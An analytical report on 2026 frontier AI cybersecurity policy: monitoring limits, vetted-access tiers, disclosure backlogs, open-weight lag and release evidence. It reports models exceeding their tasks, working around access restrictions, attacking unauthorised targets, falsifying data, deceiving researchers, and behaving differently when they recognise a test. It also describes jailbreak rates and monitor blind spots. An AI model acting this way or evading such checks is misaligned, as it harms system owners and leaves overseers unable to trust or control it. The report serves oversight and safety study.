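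Readable reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a monitor will work. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*. In tasks about security flaws, they found relevant information inside the models and showed that it influenced the output. Yet a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more common result. In a second study, on factual questions with hints from an authority, a monitor could tell whether a model had changed its answer, but seven methods failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. Developers therefore have to test the monitor itself on the behaviour it is supposed to catch.

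*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers regularly publish evidence on five conditions that chain-of-thought monitoring needs. One condition is that the model cannot do complex work without writing out its reasoning. AISI's measurement suggests that this is becoming less true. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it has not published the limit.

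### Unfamiliar behaviour and models run elsewhere

A monitor is least reliable on behaviour its designers did not expect. Activation classifiers are trained on examples, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that they may not recognise different or more complex cases. They also generally need retraining for each new model. OpenAI has increased the number of categories of misbehaviour its monitor tracks from 6 to 11, but these still include only misbehaviour that people anticipated.

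General security tools can fill part of this gap because they do not need to recognise an agent's plan. AISI's staff caught their agents through unusual outgoing data. OpenAI is adding sensors to individual machines, along with tripwires, which are decoys such as fake passwords that no legitimate task should touch. Tripwires should therefore produce very few false alarms. They can detect a new kind of break-in, but not a model that does poor research within its permissions.

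Outsiders who want to run their own monitors often see less than the developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the reasoning itself. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. AISI intends to use these summaries for monitoring during its cyber tests, so the gaps could leave an outside evaluator relying mainly on the agent's actions.

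When a model runs on someone else's computers, as open-weight and stolen models do, its developer may see none of its activity. Detection then falls to the companies that rent out computing power and to the organisations under attack.

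## Who should get access first, and what does the delay buy?

Early access does the most good when it goes to people who can quickly fix software that many others rely on. In 2026, selected defenders had Claude Mythos Preview for about five to seven months before anyone could download a similarly capable model. By the end of that time, open-source maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

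### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI tried an early form of staged access with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, because anyone could keep a copy of the published parameters.

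In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane described an alternative in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets people use it through an interface it controls. The developer can then see how people use the model, change the limits later and cut off users who break the rules. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 this way since 2020. The vetted-access schemes of 2026 depend on the same control, so they work only for models whose weights stay private.

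### What a developer can stage

A developer with this control can decide who uses the model, what it will do for them, which tools it can use and how much they can use it.

Project Glasswing staged access mainly by adding groups of users over time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that 11 other organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use Mythos Preview for defensive work, along with more than 40 that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 more organisations in June, spanning over 15 countries and fields such as power, water and healthcare.

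Anthropic later began to stage the release of capabilities rather than whole models. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the blogger George Liu explains that Mythos and Fable are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted people in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Everyone else can still use Fable for ordinary work, which they could not do when Anthropic withheld a whole model.

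Limits on tools can allow a model to find a flaw without allowing it to exploit the flaw. A model that can read source code but cannot connect to a live network may find a flaw in a bank's software, but it cannot break into the bank. Limits on usage reduce the damage if vetting fails. A typical attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra to take over AISI's hardest test network cost $168, so a thief using an account with a $1,000 daily limit could make about six such attempts a day.

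### The schemes of 2026

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of a larger program. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Two of them allow penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
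| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Vetting gets stricter with each tier. An individual who wants Defense Access shows a passport or similar document and describes their work. A company's own attack team must also provide evidence such as a security certificate and its testers' qualifications, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance. The US government helps Anthropic review applications for the top tier. All three tiers forbid extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage.

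OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two tiers. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, Daybreak Blue offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specially for security research. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, requires secure accounts and legal declarations, and restricts and monitors how people use the models.

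OpenAI also measured how often its models carried out a set of security requests. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time, or 2.0% with Blue access, compared with 95.0% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model in Red. The set probably consisted of riskier requests, such as writing exploits, although TechRadar describes them as requests that defenders usually make. OpenAI recommends Blue for everyday work such as reviewing code, and Blue would be useless for that work if it refused 98% of requests. If the set was riskier, Blue hardly loosens the limits on attack work, and OpenAI relies heavily on its vetting for Red.

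Both companies monitor approved users, though not always completely. Anthropic normally requires these users to let it store their data, but it exempts some organisations' internal work. If Anthropic later learned of a new kind of misuse, it would have no stored conversations from that work to search.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It forbids approved companies from offering the restricted abilities to their own customers without separate permission. In Anthropic's developer console, an organisation that exceeds its cap on users loses access in every workspace until it is back under the cap. OpenAI can tighten an account's limits or ban the account when it passes a set risk level.

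Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google gave its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only a restricted release and kept it from the public "for now." Withholding the whole model is simpler than sorting safe requests from dangerous ones, but it also denies the public the harmless uses.

In biology, OpenAI uses what it calls trust-based access for GPT-Rosalind, its life-science model, and Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program. Delay probably helps less in biology than in cybersecurity. A head start in cybersecurity lets defenders fix the flaws that attackers would use, but people can't be patched like software, and a vaccine usually takes longer to develop and distribute than the head start would last. An access scheme for biology therefore has to keep dangerous help away from the wrong people for as long as possible.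 If an equally capable open-weight model appeared, DNA suppliers and remote laboratories could still refuse suspicious orders.

### Does finding outrun fixing?

Outsiders can check Glasswing's results only for open-source software. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products, and that these fixes don't appear in the public count. Anthropic's models list candidate flaws in open-source projects. Outside security firms try to reproduce some of them and report the real ones to the project's maintainers, who write the fixes. Anthropic also sends some findings to maintainers without this check.

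*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Alan Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May totals for reports and fixes, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals. The two sets are only roughly comparable because the November totals include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
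| Fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic and its partners reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers fixed 532 more:

3,491 ÷ 164 ≈ 21 reports a day

532 ÷ 164 ≈ 3.2 fixes a day

Anthropic is reporting flaws faster than maintainers are fixing them. The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. At this rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

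Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, and warns that these may include false alarms. Even if half of those 3,225 were false alarms, about 2,800 real flaws would remain in the backlog, and fixing them would take more than two years.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower number of fixes, 217. VulnCheck sells data on security flaws, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject. Cornelißen found that 217 counts the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed record, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which a project has released a fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The larger number is the better measure of progress.

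VulnCheck also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of the findings are real. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed, but they reviewed only a sixth of the total. Anthropic also counts as real flaws that someone else had already reported, and flaws that the maintainer will probably never fix because they pose no realistic threat. The rate is fair evidence that the models rarely report bugs that don't exist, but much weaker evidence that a report is worth a volunteer's time.

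The maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data across the internet, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview and found only one flaw, of low severity. VulnCheck says they later rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's scanning service, rated six as low severity and had yet to judge nine. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Exaggerated ratings do harm because maintainers with long queues use them to decide what to fix first.

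According to VulnCheck, attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the flaws were not very useful to attackers, but it could also mean that defenders fixed them before anyone exploited them, which is the point of finding flaws early. The low number is therefore weak evidence of whether early access worked.

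### Who can make use of a head start?

Organisations that own their code have done much better at fixing flaws. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Anthropic's scanning product with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the open-source projects. Anthropic's explanation is that a business can repair its own code, while an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. This is convincing, though the businesses' flaws may have been easier to fix.

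Organisations that maintain widely used software and have the staff to release fixes quickly should therefore get access first. Glasswing's partners largely fit this description. Its initial funding fitted less well, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million in model credits but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write patches as well as find flaws, but people still have to check each patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time.

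Anthropic has since moved some of its support toward repair. It includes suggested patches with its reports where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project before sending a large batch of reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund for organisations that patch open-source software or automate parts of that work. The fund again provides credits, so it won't directly pay for maintainers' time.

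A fix also has to reach users. Open-source projects often publish code changes before they release the update, and an attacker can study a change to find the flaw it fixes. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned unshipped Firefox fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So some of the 629 fixes may have put users at risk until the update arrived. Projects can reduce this risk by releasing the update as soon as they publish the change.

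### How long does the head start last?

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open-weight models with closed models of similar performance. In July 2026, the best open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

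AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. The GLM-5.3 result in the table below comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI.

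| Open-weight model | Level it matched | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Single skills | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August) | Best closed models of early 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

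The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). Because separate testers agree, a lag of several months is fairly credible, though each test covers only some of the skills an attacker needs.

Mythos Preview's lead probably lasted five to seven months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, judged that similarly capable models had arrived with GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released just under five months after Glasswing began. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and Barry's estimate places GLM-5.3 slightly below Mythos Preview's level. By November, seven months after Glasswing began, Kimi K3.1 Pro had removed most of the doubt about whether another model had reached that level. In June, Anthropic had expected many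 other companies to reach it within 6 to 12 months.

A single developer can catch up faster than the average suggests. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's Kimi K3. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Moonshot released its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, three months later. Defenders who planned around the July result would have had much less time than they expected.

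The open models that catch up are often also cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model of similar skill on such tasks that came out five months later. The cost had fallen about 45-fold. The gap was smaller between Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. Defenders save money too, but cheaper searches help them less while they are still struggling to fix what they have already found.

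The old rules for disclosing flaws would use up most of a lead this short. Anthropic used to give a project 90 days before publishing a flaw, and waited another 45 days after a fix before sharing full details. If a project released a fix on the last day, the details could stay private for 135 days. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the first period to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, and the wait after a fix to 30 days. The details of a serious flaw could then stay private for at most 60 days.

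Anthropic's reason for the 30-day deadline is that other people increasingly find the same bugs. If an attacker is likely to find a flaw anyway, secrecy mainly keeps users from protecting themselves. But a deadline doesn't give an overloaded project more maintainers, and if the project misses it, attackers will learn about a flaw that has no fix. Anthropic will agree on other timelines for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It would be sensible to do the same for small projects that are clearly working through their queue of bug reports.

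Defenders with early access to each new closed model will keep some lead as long as closed models stay ahead of open ones. That lead helps with a particular flaw only if someone fixes it before open models can find it. On Glasswing's figures, the models reported about six and a half open-source flaws for every one that maintainers fixed, so extra repair capacity would help even more than a longer lead.

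### Can an open-weight developer delay anything?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with OpenAI's and Anthropic's permanent registration requirements for their most capable hacking models. At Glasswing's pace, open-source maintainers could fix about 45 flaws in two weeks.

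Once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot monitor users or ban accounts. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse this training. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. Anthropic benefits from that comparison, but the GLM-5.3 result is consistent with AISI's tests of other open models, whose safeguards hardly interfered with the testing.

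Lawfare published an argument that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", and that governments should concentrate on strengthening computer systems. The speed at which open models catch up supports the first claim. But a delay of five to seven months gives organisations time to strengthen their systems, so restricting access and improving security work together. Restricting a closed model makes much less sense once an equally capable open one is available, unless the closed model's convenience or reliability would still help attackers.

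### Are large companies favoured?

Most of Glasswing's first partners were among the largest technology companies in the world, and several sell security products. A small competitor without access could lose customers to them. By June, about 200 organisations had access, but Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools.

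One argument for Glasswing is that a fix in a common operating system protects everyone who installs it, including people at companies that never had access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. That is a good reason to start with them, but it does not justify making others wait. A fix from Microsoft does not help a clinic that never installs updates, and it cannot correct a weak password or a badly configured server.

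The October tiers are fairer because they have published criteria and individuals can apply for Defense Access. A small testing firm can also qualify for Red Team Access, but if it has no recognised accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers. A new firm without either would have to wait, even if its researchers were excellent. Anthropic could reduce this disadvantage by letting such firms start on test systems or with a small usage limit.

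### Stolen and misused accounts

Vetting shows who applied for an account, not who is using it a month later. Britain's NCSC has already seen attackers use resold access to closed models. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each approved user has a 1% chance per year of losing control of their account. For an organisation with 75 users, the chance of at least one such loss is

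1 − 0.99⁷⁵ ≈ 53%

With 25 users it is 22%, so Anthropic's lower cap for its most dangerous tier makes a considerable difference. These figures assume that thefts are independent, but a thief who breaks into a company may take several accounts at once.

Anthropic also tries to make stolen login details less useful. Organisations with Red Team Access must use phishing-resistant login, devices they control, and limits on outgoing network traffic. From December 15, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login and stop accepting long-lived access keys. These rules depend partly on applicants' own statements about their security, so spot checks would make them more credible.

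None of this stops a vetted employee from misusing an account. Legitimate penetration testing looks much like an attack, and it may be unclear to a monitor whether the target agreed to it. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that they get approval for each test, but a developer could also require a list of permitted targets before a session starts. Software could then block the model's tools from reaching anything else, as in a well-run capability test. Testers would lose some flexibility, because they often discover new systems mid-test.

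### When safeguards block defenders

AI safeguards got in the way of Hugging Face's responders after the July break-in. Defenders often have this problem because they have to show a model the attacker's commands or malicious code to understand them, and a classifier may block the conversation just because it contains an attack. Criminals can avoid the problem by using an open-weight model, so safeguards on closed models can slow defenders more than attackers.

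Trusted access is meant to solve this, but it only helps people who applied in time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days. OpenAI's agents went from one Hugging Face server to wide control in less than 13 hours, so a company that applied after noticing such an attack would probably get its answer too late. An outside security firm needs separate approval, which takes about a week, to use its access for clients. Developers could approve response teams in advance, or run an emergency line whose staff can loosen an account's safeguards for a few days and review its use afterwards.

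Anthropic warns approved members that its safeguards may still block permitted work while it refines them. A response team should therefore have a capable open-weight model ready on its own machines, where no outside classifier can interrupt the work and the victim's data stays inside the company.

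## What must be shown before access is widened?

Before giving more people access to a dangerous model, a developer needs evidence that serious failures will be rare and that its safeguards will catch most of them. GPT-6 Astra did clearly better than the previous model in OpenAI's tests, but the tests could not establish how often it would overstep in real use.

### What a capability threshold triggers

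OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sets High and Critical capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development.

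A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human intervention, or carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. These two tests are much like those in OpenAI's legal framework, and both require a closed loop. In biology, a model can reach High just by giving a novice useful help, so a chatbot without tools could qualify.

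OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the 50 deaths or $1 billion in the company's legal framework. The two documents can differ because, as OpenAI explains, the Preparedness Framework also reflects the company's own evolving practices. But a model could help with very damaging crimes without causing the severe harm that the Preparedness Framework is meant to prevent.

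OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, and collects the results in a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and the remaining risk. OpenAI notes that these reports parallel ones in Anthropic's safety policy.

The tests measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, and the results can be misleading. On 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% mark, but it had refused to answer many of them. OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a sensible precaution, because a user who got past the refusals might get correct answers. OpenAI is also retiring a test of protein design after some unfinished versions of the model found a label in the test's software containing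 "single_true", which revealed that only one of the five options was right.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI tightened its controls on August 7, 2026, when it had concluded only that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Acting on a suspicion makes sense because a test shows only what a model did on that occasion, and the model might do more with better tools or more time.

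The April 2025 framework sets a stricter rule than OpenAI appeared to follow. It requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some smaller-scale work under its new August controls, which satisfied the rule only if those controls count as the missing standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original 2023 framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously.

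OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on August 28 and concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical. It did not say then how much experts had guided Astra's attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. The system card, published two days later, reports that experts supervised Astra for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research. This is good evidence that Astra met the "without human intervention" condition. The first test also requires success against "many" systems, and the browser and operating system are only two, so OpenAI was being cautious in treating Astra as Critical.

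Release began on September 3, 27 days after the first warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), some organisations in the Daybreak scheme got access first, with paying customers and software developers to follow within days. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, writes that this version would review and patch code but refused to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates that a flaw is usable.

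### How much do the refusals prove?

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 88.4% to 94.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%, with an interval of 53.9% to 64.1%. The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the improvement.

However, the comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's attacking programs wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half the prompts did come from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise one attacker's style.

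A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a persistent attacker by itself. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten prompts would give the attacker a 59% chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack. Customers' requests also pass through classifiers, which OpenAI left out of this test. Four private security firms tested the whole system and were told which safeguard had blocked them, but they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added defences against them. The results support using refusals as one of several layers of protection.

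Stronger refusals also block more harmless requests. In biology, the nonprofit SecureBio found that Astra with safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but blocked 4.7% of harmless ones, up from 1%.

### How much do the decoys prove?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would again attack systems outside its task. The test used the hardest ExploitGym problems, with a second flag planted in a nearby service that the model was not authorized to attack. With production safeguards off, Sol attacked these decoys in 56% of tests according to the September 1 figures, or 55.4% according to the system card, while Astra never attacked them.

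Astra solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems but left the decoy alone even when it failed, which the agents in July had not done. OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorized actions in training, but it had not built decoys like these into the training tasks. The result is some evidence that Astra learned a general lesson, though a clean record does not rule out failures.

Suppose a model fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still happen one time in 20:

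(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures this would mean in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

OpenAI also reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of its decoy runs. A rate that low implies more than 400 runs, so if the runs were independent, the upper bound on the attack rate would be below about 0.75%.

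The runs were probably not independent, because an agent given the same task repeatedly tends to do the same thing. The test also used only two decoy services. If Astra's behaviour depends mainly on the kind of service it finds, the test amounts to two trials, and two trials without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 78%. A developer could learn more from a few runs against each of 100 different decoys than from hundreds of runs against two.

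Detecting rare failures takes very large tests. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500. A test of 300 runs would have had a 1.3% chance of including at least one, and the company would have needed about 70,000 runs without a break-in to rule out a rate that high.

### Failures that remained

Outside tests found behaviour that the decoy test missed. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, where internet access seemed to be on, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some runs it invented identities and tried to get malicious code into simulated open-source projects, much as Claude Mythos 5 had done to a real one. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500 runs, though the true rate could still be about 1.3%.

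A model with a 12% failure rate would almost never get through 400 decoy runs without a failure, as Astra did. Astra must therefore behave differently in decoy runs than in the setting where it failed 12% of the time, so a bound on its failure rate in one is weak evidence about the rate in the other.

| Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
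| Caused an unintended outcome in office tasks, with rules on asking first | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Gave in to instructions hidden in outside content within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |

The security company Gray Swan measured the hidden-instruction attacks, and Apollo Research ran the simulated research task. Astra did better than Sol on every row, but an office agent that sends data or makes a purchase without permission even a few times in a hundred would still be a serious problem. These tests were deliberately hard, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower.

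The Preparedness Framework lists trying to escape a container and lying to a user as examples of evidence that a model does not follow instructions reliably. By a similar standard, the AISI and Apollo results count against Astra. OpenAI also cannot argue that Astra is unable to do serious harm by itself, an argument the framework would accept for a weaker model. OpenAI therefore has to rely on evidence about Astra's behaviour and on the safeguards around it.

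According to the system card, OpenAI was confident in releasing Astra, even though it was harder to monitor than Sol, because it did better on alignment tests. But researchers use a model's written reasoning to check whether its good behaviour in a test is genuine, so the tests become less convincing if the reasoning becomes less informative.

### If the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In Apollo's tests, Astra wrote in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at the highest, that it was being evaluated. Apollo, which had only three days to test the model, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

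Suppose Astra recognised half of 300 clean trials as tests and would have behaved well in those whatever its usual habits. Only the other 150 trials would then be informative, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour would double from 1% to 2%. If it recognised all 300, the trials would provide no bound. Researchers can count only the cases where the model writes down its suspicion, so the true share of recognised trials may be higher.

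Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often suspected that AISI's world was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, the 12% figure would overstate the danger. But Claude models had earlier attacked real systems after deciding that they were simulated, so a model's belief that a target is fake does little to protect real systems. AISI is running further experiments on this.

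Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of OpenAI's simulated Codex tasks, which were drawn from real staff work, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. OpenAI also had a judge pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. The judge chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, where a perfect simulation would be chosen 50% of the time. These results make the comparison between the two models fairly credible.

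The absolute rate, about one serious flag in 1,600 tasks for Astra, is less useful because OpenAI's staff do not give agents the same work as hospitals, banks or criminals do. OpenAI itself treats the simulation mainly as evidence about internal use. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on LessWrong, objects more broadly to drawing conclusions about alignment from failure counts in mundane tasks. The objection is right about rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, which such counts would miss. But it is still useful to know that one model oversteps half as often as another in everyday work.

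### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on September 28 that it was withholding the model for safety reasons. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help.

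The decision shows that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release even when the company has a commercial reason to go ahead. It also shows that good results for one version do not carry over to the next, so a developer has to repeat its tests on each new version, even one that seems like a small upgrade.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both models. GPT-6 Astra had also deceived people and exceeded its task in some tests, so the models presumably differed in how often or how severely they misbehaved. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests to know OpenAI's threshold. The framework requires a pass mark for each safeguard but leaves the numbers to internal reports.

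### Evidence for each step

How much evidence a developer needs depends on how many people will use the model and what the safeguards will catch. Suppose it has n clean trials and plans N runs at the next stage, and its safeguards miss a share m of failures. Then the expected number of failures that get through is at most about

(3/n) × N × m

With 3,000 clean trials, 100,000 planned runs and safeguards that miss 5% of failures, the formula gives 5 missed failures. To reduce that to 1, the developer could run 15,000 clean trials, improve the safeguards until they miss only 1% of failures, or plan for 20,000 runs. The formula assumes that the next stage resembles the trials and that the safeguards miss failures at random. If either assumption is wrong, the true number could be higher.

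No laboratory test could be large enough for a product that will be run hundreds of millions of times. Staged access helps because monitoring each group's use provides evidence for deciding whether to widen access further. The middle column below comes from OpenAI's framework and its account of Astra's release. The right-hand column is inferred from the incidents and test results of 2026.

| Widening step | Published by OpenAI | Inferred |
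|---|---|---|
| From testing to staff use | Safeguards during development if the model is Critical; for Astra, also an alignment test that can block internal use, a restricted first period and monitoring of all tool use | No message gets out of the sandbox; staff pause staged incidents in time; the developer can explain any attempt to break out during training |
| From staff to vetted outsiders | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports; a judgment that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Outside tests of the same version; many different kinds of temptation; a published upper bound on serious failures |
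| From vetted outsiders to the public | Gradual release with monitoring for abuse, listed as a possible safeguard | Rates of failures and false alarms in the first group; proof that the developer can fix a new jailbreak quickly |
| From standard to looser cyber limits | Identity checks and stronger account security | A low rate of misuse among approved users; software that confines the model to permitted targets |

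Loosening the limits for approved users should be a separate decision, because it can change what a model will do as much as a new release does. The system card shows that Daybreak Blue access is much looser than the default for some kinds of work. Astra completed 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits with Blue access, compared with 2.4% without it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 2.0% with Blue access had made the tier look almost as strict as the default.

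### When to narrow access again

OpenAI's framework is less specific about reversing a decision. If the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard is not working as expected, it promises to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. A major change in how people can use a model, such as publishing its weights, requires new reports if the old ones no longer apply, but neither rule automatically withdraws access.

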